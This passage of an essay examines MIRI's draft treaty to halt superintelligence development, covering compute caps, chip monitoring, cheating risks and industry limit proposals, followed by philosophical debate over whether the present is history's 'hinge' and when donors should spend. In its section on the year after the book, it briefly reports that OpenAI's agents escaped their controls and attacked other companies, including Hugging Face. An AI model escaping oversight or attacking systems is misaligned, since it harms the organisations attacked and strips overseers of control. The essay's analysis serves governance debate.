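In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would bring in as many other countries as possible. The team says the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it then, but admits that the political will didn't exist.

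The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, counted in individual arithmetic operations:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Coalition approves and monitors the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could train another system like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using the models they already had, and developers could still make specialised systems for jobs such as driving cars or discovering drugs.

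The coalition would track the chips to check that everyone obeys. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 altogether in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity consumption and reports from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the machines.

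In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (May 2026), Bourgon says this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. By his account, three companies design the chips for large training runs, one Taiwanese company manufactures 90% of them, and one Dutch company supplies the machines to make them. Future chips might need a licence that expires unless renewed each month. Bourgon says engineers already know how to do most of this, and the main gap is making chips that an untrustworthy owner can't tamper with.

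The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable, make training much cheaper, or help people train AI outside monitored facilities. Work on better AI chips would stop too. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier progress. They suggest paying some of them to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

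If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or military force.

The halt would last until building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting it include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods work, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. MIRI doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and says it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't even attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human minds first and leave alignment to those smarter people, which could take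 a very long time.

### Would rivals cheat?

A country that stopped alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Rival projects are also the reason doom looks overdetermined, and the draft addresses the problem by binding all of them.

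Cheating would still be possible. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a determined intelligence service would probably notice it. A few researchers looking for a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find, as the draft's commentary acknowledges.

The draft also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that openly quit might be able to build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive plan partly because governments are more likely to accept it.

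Bourgon's main answer to defection is that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control". A government that expects superintelligence to kill its own citizens gains nothing by building it first. That works well for leaders who share MIRI's view, but an agreement would be least stable if its members believed only part of the argument for it. A leader who puts the danger at 10% may fear a rival's superintelligence more than her own, and may cheat because she suspects the rival of cheating. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk of somebody else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

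### Wouldn't better algorithms defeat the limits?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²², few enough that nobody would need permission to train it.

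Someone with 16 unmonitored chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would need about two years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations. After about four years of such progress in training efficiency, they could train an equally capable model in about a week. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, even if it is possible.

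Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would.

The restrictions on research are meant to prevent all this, so the agreement depends on the part that is hardest to verify. The restrictions wouldn't have to work perfectly. Bourgon points out that tens of thousands of people have the skills to edit the genes of human embryos, but hardly anyone does it, because colleagues would shun them and funders would withdraw their money. A similar taboo might slow AI research considerably. But a taboo that slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would only extend those four years to about eleven, which might not be enough, since MIRI has decades in mind.

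### Would a pause only delay the problem?

A halt is useful only if something improves while it lasts. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. They want an agreement that can last for decades because leaders could end it early if the problem turned out easier. Governments would also need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if somebody solved alignment quickly.

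Some of the best alignment research may require AI systems that the halt would forbid. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point about a different plan, in which the leading companies stop just short of superintelligence and use their most advanced AIs to study alignment. Researchers would have much better models under that plan than under a halt, but they would have a few months to work instead of decades.

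Scher and colleagues share Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt that AI can solve alignment before it becomes dangerous. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers address that doubt only for failures that people know how to measure. The draft agreement would let people keep running existing models, so a later halt would leave them with better tools to use during it but would also be more likely to come too late.

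### Why would governments act on a disputed forecast?

Many people who have thought about the risk consider it small. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026, superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events, gave a median 2.4% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. But superforecasters have badly underestimated AI before. They gave a 2.3% chance that it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

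A critic of MIRI's communications strategy put the chance of doom this century below 20% and thought it premature to shut down a field based on informal arguments and analogies. He complained that MIRI rarely predicted anything that would happen before doom, so nobody could test its theory in time. Someone replied that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another commenter pointed out that the same scientists also make predictions for 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious if they didn't. The critic has the stronger argument. The misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 supports MIRI's theory only to the extent that the theory predicted it and rival theories didn't.

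MIRI's strongest reply is that governments don't need to believe doom is nearly certain to want a halt. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough, since nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Bourgon himself isn't always nearly certain of doom. He told Clearer Thinking that on some days he puts the chance of things going very badly at 75% or more, and on others at 25%, and that he considers all of these figures unacceptable. In September 2026, Soares wrote that the claim that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers.

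People who accept 10% may still disagree about a halt, because it would also delay cures for diseases and other benefits. Bourgon says this weighs on him. A government that tracks chips and questions scientists could also abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close but much less so if it is far off, since the government would have its new powers from the first day.

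Bourgon admits he doesn't know how to get from today's politics to a consensus among world leaders. He takes some comfort from the nuclear arms race, which many clever people in the 1950s expected to end in disaster. In his account, President Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, and this helped bring him to negotiate with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But the first START treaty, which cut both sides' long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

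### The year after the book

Yudkowsky's 2022 post predicted that humanity wouldn't even try very hard to solve alignment. By late 2025, he and his colleagues had a much larger audience. MIRI (2025) reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive within a year, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. It added that whether any of this would lead to action "remains to be seen".

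On the book's first anniversary in September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien celebrated "still being alive and fighting" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They gave away a thousand electronic copies of the book and asked readers to pass them on because "we need all hands on deck". The book had been an instant bestseller, praised by people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress.

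Most of the changes they listed were in AI itself. In March, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. OpenAI's agents began escaping their controls in May and attacked other companies in July. OpenAI didn't disclose this until the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was much worse than the first announcements suggested.

MIRI still wants a halt, but Bourgon now describes a way to reach one in stages. The United States and China might first agree not to let companies release downloadable models with dangerous hacking abilities. Both might want this for their own security, and each could easily check whether the other was complying. They could then give notice of large training runs, track chips more closely, and use the trust they had built to negotiate a stricter agreement. Bourgon doesn't think they have ten or twenty years for this.

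MIRI is also appealing directly to the public through an advertising campaign it launched in November 2026, with plans for a film in cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) doubted that the campaign would persuade newcomers, because it never defines superintelligence or explains why superintelligence would kill anyone. A commenter who replied was more favourable, noting that plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

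### Has anyone pulled the lever?

Soon after the July attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat, according to *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some of their leaders, signed a statement that month asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" progress across the industry.

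One blogger took hope from this reaction, although he had raised his probability of doom from about 3% to 17% in August. He had feared that AI would go from harmless to lethal in a single jump, leaving no time to respond. Instead there had been several frightening but survivable incidents, and people were paying attention. He still gave humanity only a 30% chance of identifying a dangerous AI and stopping it in time.

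His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks warnings never work. But a warning helps only if people hear about it, and the public didn't learn of the escapes that began in May until late July. The official response is also hard to examine, because the White House adopted a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott and colleagues. The framework is also limited, because testing a model doesn't stop anyone from training it.

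OpenAI came closer to the idea of a halt in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, with safeguards before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

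Like MIRI's draft, this plan would make further progress depend on safety, but companies could keep building more powerful systems until they reached the first limit, and then move on to the next. Also, no government would enforce their promises, and a company that made no promise could carry on as before.

Choosing the limit would be difficult as well. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that companies divide text into different numbers of tokens, the small pieces a model predicts one at a time. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 90 on a logarithmic scale. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the average errors per token will be 0.9 and 0.6. The second model would seem much closer to a limit of 0.5, although neither is better. Measuring the error per letter would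 remove this problem, but nobody knows at which score models become dangerous. Pachocki himself expects "further transformative capabilities" at a certain range of scores but doesn't know what they will be.

Anthropic has also argued for pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on the subject, listing five things that AI legislation should include and steps the company had already taken on its own. A law of that kind might give a government part of the off switch that MIRI asked for in 2024, but companies can keep training until somebody uses it.

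### Six to twelve months

Any of these efforts might eventually grow into a halt, but some researchers think there is hardly any time left. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that AI will greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and that, without a slowdown, superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028. He thinks that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment during that acceleration, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months of his November post. Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion and, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

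Jurkovic thinks most people without technical skills who work on AI safety are pursuing plans that won't pay off in time. He recommends that they instead press the AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or lobby California for a law or an executive order. He also suggests lobbying the federal government if an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face attack happens within six months.

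None of these is the global agreement that MIRI wants. California can't bind a Chinese company, and Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pause by the whole United States would gain only about six months. Those months could still matter if they gave governments time to negotiate. The federal plan depends on a disaster that is survivable but large enough to frighten officials in Washington, and nobody can control whether one happens.

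The shortage of time has also sharpened a dispute about whether the more careful companies should stop by themselves. Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that they should work for a global pause but keep a backup plan. Under this backup, if the race continues, they would pause together for as long as their lead lasts, use the time for alignment research, and release a superintelligence just before their rivals can. He objects to giving up the backup for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause, or none.

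The increase needed to justify stopping depends on the conditional claim. Suppose the backup plan would double the odds that superintelligence turns out well, and that stopping now would give up this benefit. Hana, who thinks superintelligence is 99% likely to be fatal, should favour stopping if it raised the chance of a lasting global halt from 5% to 6%. Ivan, who thinks it is 50% likely to be fatal, would need that chance to rise to about 37%.

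## Does near-certain doom make the present more pivotal, or less?

If the next few years will decide whether humanity survives, they may be the most important years in history. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim in 1984, when he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that we live during the "hinge" of history. He thought humanity was passing through its most dangerous period, and that if we acted wisely, our descendants could spread through the galaxy.

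Parfit asserted this with little argument. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to make the claim precise enough to assess. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. Under this definition, the hinge of history claim is that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. MacAskill chose this definition because he wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should give their money away now or save it.

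### Pivotal times and influential times

A time can be pivotal without being influential. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape humanity's whole future but has no way of knowing it. He lives at a pivotal time, but more resources wouldn't help him because he wouldn't know what to do with them. By contrast, someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would count as highly influential even if she never tried.

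Knowing about a danger isn't enough to prevent it. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) mentions a herd of triceratops that glimpses the asteroid about to wipe them out. That day was the most pivotal in the history of the dinosaurs, but they could do nothing to change the outcome.

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to human extinction. If extinction were likely and nobody could prevent it, the danger would be of historical interest but wouldn't affect what anyone should do. A high risk matters for action only if people can do an unusual amount to reduce it. The risk also has to be unusually high compared with other times. If it will be even higher in a later century, that century may matter more, and if it stays high forever, there isn't much of a future to save, as Thorstad's models showed.

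Influence also varies between people alive at the same time. MacAskill points out that a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make the present influential for someone else. In the same few years, an American president who might negotiate a halt agreement could be extremely influential while most voters have hardly any influence.

### Why near certainty might make the present matter less

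Someone who accepts the fatalist claim must conclude that humanity is in the same position as the triceratops. The overall claim is less extreme but supports a similar conclusion, because it implies that most of what anyone might do to change the outcome will fail or won't happen.

On the logistic success curve, a year of work that improves the odds of survival by a tenth raises the chance of survival about 24 times as much when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 1%.

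Yudkowsky worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, because he thought effort would change the chance of survival most then. By 2022 he thought that chance was close to zero. If he was right both times, the most pivotal period had already passed.

Other people suspect, for different reasons, that the most influential time has already passed. When MacAskill published an early version of his argument as a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), Carl Shulman replied that 1960 might have been a much better time to start reducing long-run risks. Alan Turing and other pioneers had already discussed the dangers of intelligent machines, but hardly anyone was working on them. Founding a field usually achieves far more per person than making an established one 1% bigger. Another commenter first put the chance that the most influential moment was in the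 past at 20%, then raised it to more than 50% after considering that earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round.

Yudkowsky's version works only if his earlier estimate was right. If alignment was always as hard as he now believes, humanity may never have had anything like a 50% chance. In that case, humanity would have been near the bottom of the curve all along, and only his estimate would have changed. Shulman's version doesn't have this problem, because a neglected field offers easy progress however hard the whole task turns out to be.

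In any case, nobody can send money back to 1960, so anyone deciding what to do only has to compare the present with the future. Similarly, a patient who missed the best time for an operation still has to choose between having it today and having it next year.

### Why it might make the present matter more

If humanity has only a few years left, the present is easily the most influential time remaining, because there are no later times to compare it with. But it could rank first and still offer little influence. The last hour on a sinking ship is the most influential hour its passengers have left, even if all they can do is write letters.

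A pessimist who wants to show that the present is pivotal must identify something people could do soon to prevent the disaster. MIRI thinks an international agreement to halt AI development could prevent it. Suppose Karim believes that humanity will certainly die without such an agreement and has a 40% chance of surviving with one, and that governments must sign it within five years. Those years are then extremely pivotal, because signing would raise the chance of survival by 40 percentage points. If he thought the present course carried only a 20% risk, no decision could raise it by more than 20 points. Greater pessimism about the present course can therefore make changing it more valuable.

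But if Karim also puts doom at 99% overall, then to be consistent he must give governments only a 2.5% chance of signing, since 40% of 2.5% is 1%. Whether the present is influential then depends on how easily people can change that 2.5%. A campaign that doubled it to 5% would add one percentage point to the chance of survival. A donor who paid for a thousandth of the campaign would add ten in a million, about as much as a whole career adds under the simplest estimate of microdooms.

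The conditional claim and the overall claim therefore have opposite implications for how pivotal the present is. As Karim grows more certain that superintelligence would be fatal, more depends on whether anyone builds it, but as he grows more certain that somebody will build it anyway, his own efforts are less likely to matter. His reason for thinking an agreement is unlikely also matters. A few conversations might change the odds a lot if most leaders have never considered an agreement, but they might not change the odds at all if he expects governments to cheat whatever anybody tells them.

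MacAskill describes another reason to think the present is pivotal, what he calls the value lock-in view, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On this view, the first superintelligence will be able to use the resources of the accessible universe as it likes, so its goals, or the values of any people who control it, will determine the rest of the future. Its arrival would then be the most important event in history even if doom were certain. But the people alive at the time would be influential only if they could affect the AI's goals or whether anyone built it.

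### Spend the money now or save it?

MacAskill's definition matters most to donors. At 5% a year after inflation, invested money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. A donor who cares equally about people no matter when they live might therefore leave the money to trustworthy successors, unless today's opportunities are far better than theirs will be.

Extinction is another reason to spend now, because savings do no good if nobody is alive to use them. Let G be the number of times the money grows, S the chance that humanity survives to spend it, and L the influentialness of the later time compared with today's. Investing does more good than spending now if

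G × S × L > 1.

With a 1% chance of survival, money that would grow 17,000-fold over 200 years has an expected growth of about 170-fold. Investing for 200 years is therefore better than spending now, unless the same sum would do less than 1/170 as much good after survival as it would today. Over 20 years, the money grows only 2.65-fold, so at the same 1% chance, spending now is better unless the same sum would do more than about 38 times as much good later.

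| Years invested | Chance of survival | Average value of each $1 saved | Later influence at which saving and spending are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | $173 | 1/170 of today's |
| 20 | 1% | $0.03 | 38 times today's |
| 20 | 50% | $1.33 | 3/4 of today's |
| 5 | 50% | $0.64 | 1.6 times today's |

The results for a 1% chance of survival are so different because the same total risk is spread over different periods. Spread evenly, it comes to about 2.3% a year over 200 years, or about 21% a year over 20 years. At a 5% return, savings grow fast enough to offset the risk only if it is below about 4.8% a year, which is true in the 200-year case but not the 20-year one.

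The 20-year calculation fits near-certain doom views much better, though even 20 years is too long for some people who hold them. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity doesn't have a decade. A pessimist could still save money for 200 years and hope that enormous growth in the 1% of cases where humanity survives would make up for the other 99%. But if humanity survived because an aligned superintelligence had ended the danger, money might no longer buy any extra safety, in which case its influence would be far below 1/170 of today's. Saving makes more sense for a pessimist who hopes for a 200-year halt, since alignment could still be unsolved when it ends.

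The formula also depends on money being able to do some good today. If it can't, as a fatalist about the present course might think, then any chance of using the money later is better than spending it on AI safety now. Near-certain doom is therefore a reason to hurry only for people who think spending now can help.

Donors who expect AI to transform the world soon disagree about how fast to spend. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that his money will stop mattering at the "singularity", when AI transforms everything, and that he should give equal amounts each year until then. If he knew the singularity was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year. If he knew it was ten years away, he would give 10%. If he thought the two dates equally likely, he would give 15% a year for five years, then 5% a year if it hadn't come.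 Using a model with a realistic spread of dates around a median of seven years, he calculates that he should give about 20% in the first year and less in later ones.

MacAskill now recommends that large donors wait, though not for 200 years. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during the period when AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold by then, and that donors could hire AIs as researchers instead of struggling to find human ones.

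This plan doesn't depend on the 1% chance of survival, because the donor spends the money before the disaster. Suppose a pessimist expects her investments to grow tenfold and is 90% sure she can spend them in time. Waiting is then better unless money does less than a ninth as much good during the explosion as it does today.

It might well do less than that, because AI may speed up research much more than diplomacy. A donor who saved everything for the final months might be able to buy a lot of technical research but not a treaty.

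Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* adds that other donors' investments will grow too. A billion dollars might be half of all the philanthropic money spent this year. If it and the fortunes now tied up in AI companies both grew tenfold, it might be $10 billion out of $1 trillion a year, or 1%. MacAskill suggested that a large donor might spend about 5% of her present budget before the end of 2029, and Manifund thinks 30% to 50% would be better. Manifund also wants donors to act while humans still have some power, and doubts that they should wait for a more capable AI and then pay it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment. People who expect doom should find Manifund's case stronger than MacAskill's, because they think nobody will be able to trust such an AI.

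### How unlikely is it that we live at the hinge?

The discussion so far has assumed that the dangers are as pessimists describe them. MacAskill's 2020 paper argues that we should doubt any description that puts us at the most influential time in history. He estimates that if humanity survived and settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could live after us. Before considering any evidence, he says, you should treat yourself as equally likely to be any one of them. The chance that you are among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million.

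Evidence can overcome a low starting probability, or prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3. He sees no reason to give informal arguments about AI three million times as much weight.

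The comparison makes the task sound harder than it is. Bayes factors multiply when the evidence is independent, so 15 independent trials with a factor of 3 each would have a combined factor of about 14 million. But the arguments for near-certain doom are far from independent, since many come from the same few people and rest on the same assumptions.

MacAskill also finds the hinge claim "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically unlikely, but nobody is suspicious when they see a jumble. If the cards come out in perfect order, people should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if you conclude that you live at the most influential time ever, the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with your reasoning.

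People have often believed they lived at such a moment. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the neighbouring states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". In his 2019 post, MacAskill listed others who might have had similar evidence, including the first Christians and people who lived through the Reformation and the world wars. He guessed that someone living at an ordinary time would have at least a 1% chance of seeing strong evidence that their time was the hinge of history. If so, such evidence has a Bayes factor of at most 100.

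That is a fair warning against trusting a feeling of urgency, but it groups together very different kinds of evidence. Li Si could say that an opportunity to unite China might not return, but he couldn't point to a technology that might kill everyone on Earth. The right test is how often people in ordinary times have had evidence as good as what we have today about AI, whereas MacAskill's 1% is a guess about evidence of every kind.

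Toby Ord accepted that no available evidence could overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but thought it was the wrong prior. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Ord therefore gave earlier times a higher chance of being decisive. He measured history in lives instead of years, and since about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, he arrived at a prior of between 2.5% and 5% for the coming century.

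MacAskill replied that the same rule would have made the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person ever to live. Ord answered that he wouldn't apply it to strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from coming later. But he admitted that, with time measured in centuries, the simplest version of his rule would have given humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a decisive event.

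The two priors differ by a factor of thousands at least, and neither man had a decisive argument for his own. MacAskill has also conceded that people deciding how to act don't need to compare the present with the whole of the future. They can pass money on for perhaps a thousand years, so they only need to know whether the present is unusually influential within that period. The forum post *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* supposes that the next thousand years contain one 20-year period in which people should spend their savings. Before considering any evidence, the chance that we are in that period is then 1 in 50, which is low enough to justify scepticism but high enough for evidence to overcome easily.

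MacAskill has since become much less sceptical. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had been informally comparing two methods of predicting the future. The first is to assume that broad trends will continue and that the present isn't special, and the second is to try to understand how a particular change works. He thought the second had done better on the early spread of Covid-19, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He now believes the next five or ten years "really are a special time", partly because AI investment is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters tend to use the first method and don't share many of his views.

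### What if few people come after us?

MacAskill's low prior depends on humanity having a vast future, which people who expect doom deny. If the present generation is nearly the last, far fewer people could turn out to be more influential than those alive now.

The main objection in Mogensen's *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) is that MacAskill defines the hinge claim so that it can be true only if humanity survives for a very long time. On that definition, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge could stop worrying about extinction. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that our survival is in doubt. Mogensen suggests assuming instead that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which is compatible with a serious risk that there will be none.

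The prior then rises enormously. Suppose a competition is equally likely to have 10 entrants or 1,000, and you know nothing about how good they are. Your chance of winning is the average of 1/10 and 1/1,000, or about 5%, not the 1/505 you would get by using the average number of entrants. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the competition is small. In the same way, nearly all of your chance of being unusually influential comes from the possibility that the future is short.

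In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That alone gives you at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. If you put the probability of doom at 99%, your chance is about 1 in 7,800. Raising it to 1 in 10 would then take a Bayes factor of roughly 860 instead of millions.

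So a pessimist does have an answer to the low prior, but it isn't evidence that you can do anything about doom. Nearly all of the increase in your probability of being among the million most influential people comes from cases in which nobody lives after us. In those cases, you only have to stand out among your contemporaries, as the leader of a large company or a small country probably does.

The hinge gets its importance from the claim that people alive today can affect whether trillions of others ever live. In a 2020 correction to his post, MacAskill clarified that he was arguing against the combined claim that we live at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead of us. If doom is nearly certain, that combination is less likely. With a 1% chance of survival, and a hundred trillion people to come if we survive, its prior probability falls from 1 in 100 million to 1 in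 10 billion.

Mogensen's definition is still better for deciding what to do, since people can have a lot of influence over an outcome that they fail to bring about. A 1% chance of a hundred trillion people is an expected population of a trillion. But a pessimist who adopts this definition has to show that somebody can change that 1%, and a small expected population isn't evidence that anyone can.

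### When being important is a bad sign

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen uses the low prior to argue for doom. Suppose 100 billion people will ever live if humanity destroys itself, and 100 trillion if it survives. Either way, 10 billion of them live during the dangerous period when humanity could destroy itself. Those 10 billion are more important than everybody else because they can affect whether humanity has a long future. They make up 10% of everyone if humanity dies out and 0.01% if it survives.

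Assuming you are equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, you are a thousand times more likely to be in the important group if humanity dies out than if it survives. Someone who gave humanity a 95% chance of survival should therefore lower it to about 2% on learning that she is in that group. The argument resembles the older "doomsday argument", in which a similar conclusion follows from how early in history we were born. Mogensen agrees with the many philosophers who think that argument fails, but he argues that the usual reply to it doesn't work against his version.

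Mogensen sees one good way to avoid the conclusion, which is to deny that we are so important. Perhaps the world's institutions are so large and complicated that nothing we do to reduce the danger makes a noticeable difference. We would then be "mere spectators", and spectators are common enough that being one is no evidence of how long humanity will last. He doesn't know which conclusion is right but leans toward the view that we are spectators.

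Both conclusions weaken the case for trying to save the world. Suppose Karim gives humanity a 1% chance of survival. If he accepted the argument in full, he would have to lower that to about 1 in 100,000, and doubling the chance would then achieve almost nothing. If he instead decided that he was powerless, he could keep his 1% estimate but would have no reason to work on improving the odds.

Giving up campaigning because of this argument would be a mistake, though. The argument depends on treating each of us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live, and philosophers still disagree about whether that is legitimate. It also depends on treating people's importance as something they have observed, when it is an estimate based on the same uncertain arguments about AI. Evidence about whether particular governments would sign and keep an agreement is much more directly relevant to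 the decision to campaign.

### Will later people have more influence?

MacAskill's other argument against the hinge claim is that influentialness has been rising for centuries. An educated European in 1600 typically believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw could produce mice. He knew nothing about most of the dangers that might have wiped out humanity, and he thought slavery was natural. MacAskill would rather such a person had left his money to us than tried to improve the distant future himself. The same applies, less clearly, to somebody in 1970, before scientists had the idea of nuclear winter and before Parfit had made population ethics a serious subject. Since knowledge is still growing, we should expect our successors to use money better than we can.

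Mogensen raises several objections to this in his 2022 reply. If influence has been rising, we must be more influential than everyone who came before us, which should also seem unlikely by MacAskill's own reasoning. It's also unclear what counts as spending. MacAskill classes recruiting more altruists as investment, yet he suggests that shaping a religion's values may have been one of the few good ways to spend in 1600. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, nearly everything people do to prevent extinction would be investment, and the choice between spending and investing would disappear.

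His most damaging objection is that MacAskill tracks how much good people can do by spending, but not how much they can do by investing. If both had risen equally fast over the centuries, the trend in spending would make it look as if we should save for later, even though neither choice would be better. To decide between them, people need to know how the gap has changed, and MacAskill doesn't try to measure it.

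For someone who thinks doom is near, the simpler problem is that the trend may not have time to continue. Wiser successors can't use our savings if they never exist. MacAskill counts this risk separately from influentialness, as a reason to discount the future, which is why the formula for saving has one term for survival and another for later influence. A person can agree with him that people in 2100 would be far more influential than we are, if anyone is alive then, and still spend everything now.

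MacAskill's argument also unexpectedly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's hope of leaving alignment to people with enhanced minds. In his terms, they expect the most influential alignment researchers to live later, and the best use of money today is to make sure those researchers get the chance to do the work.
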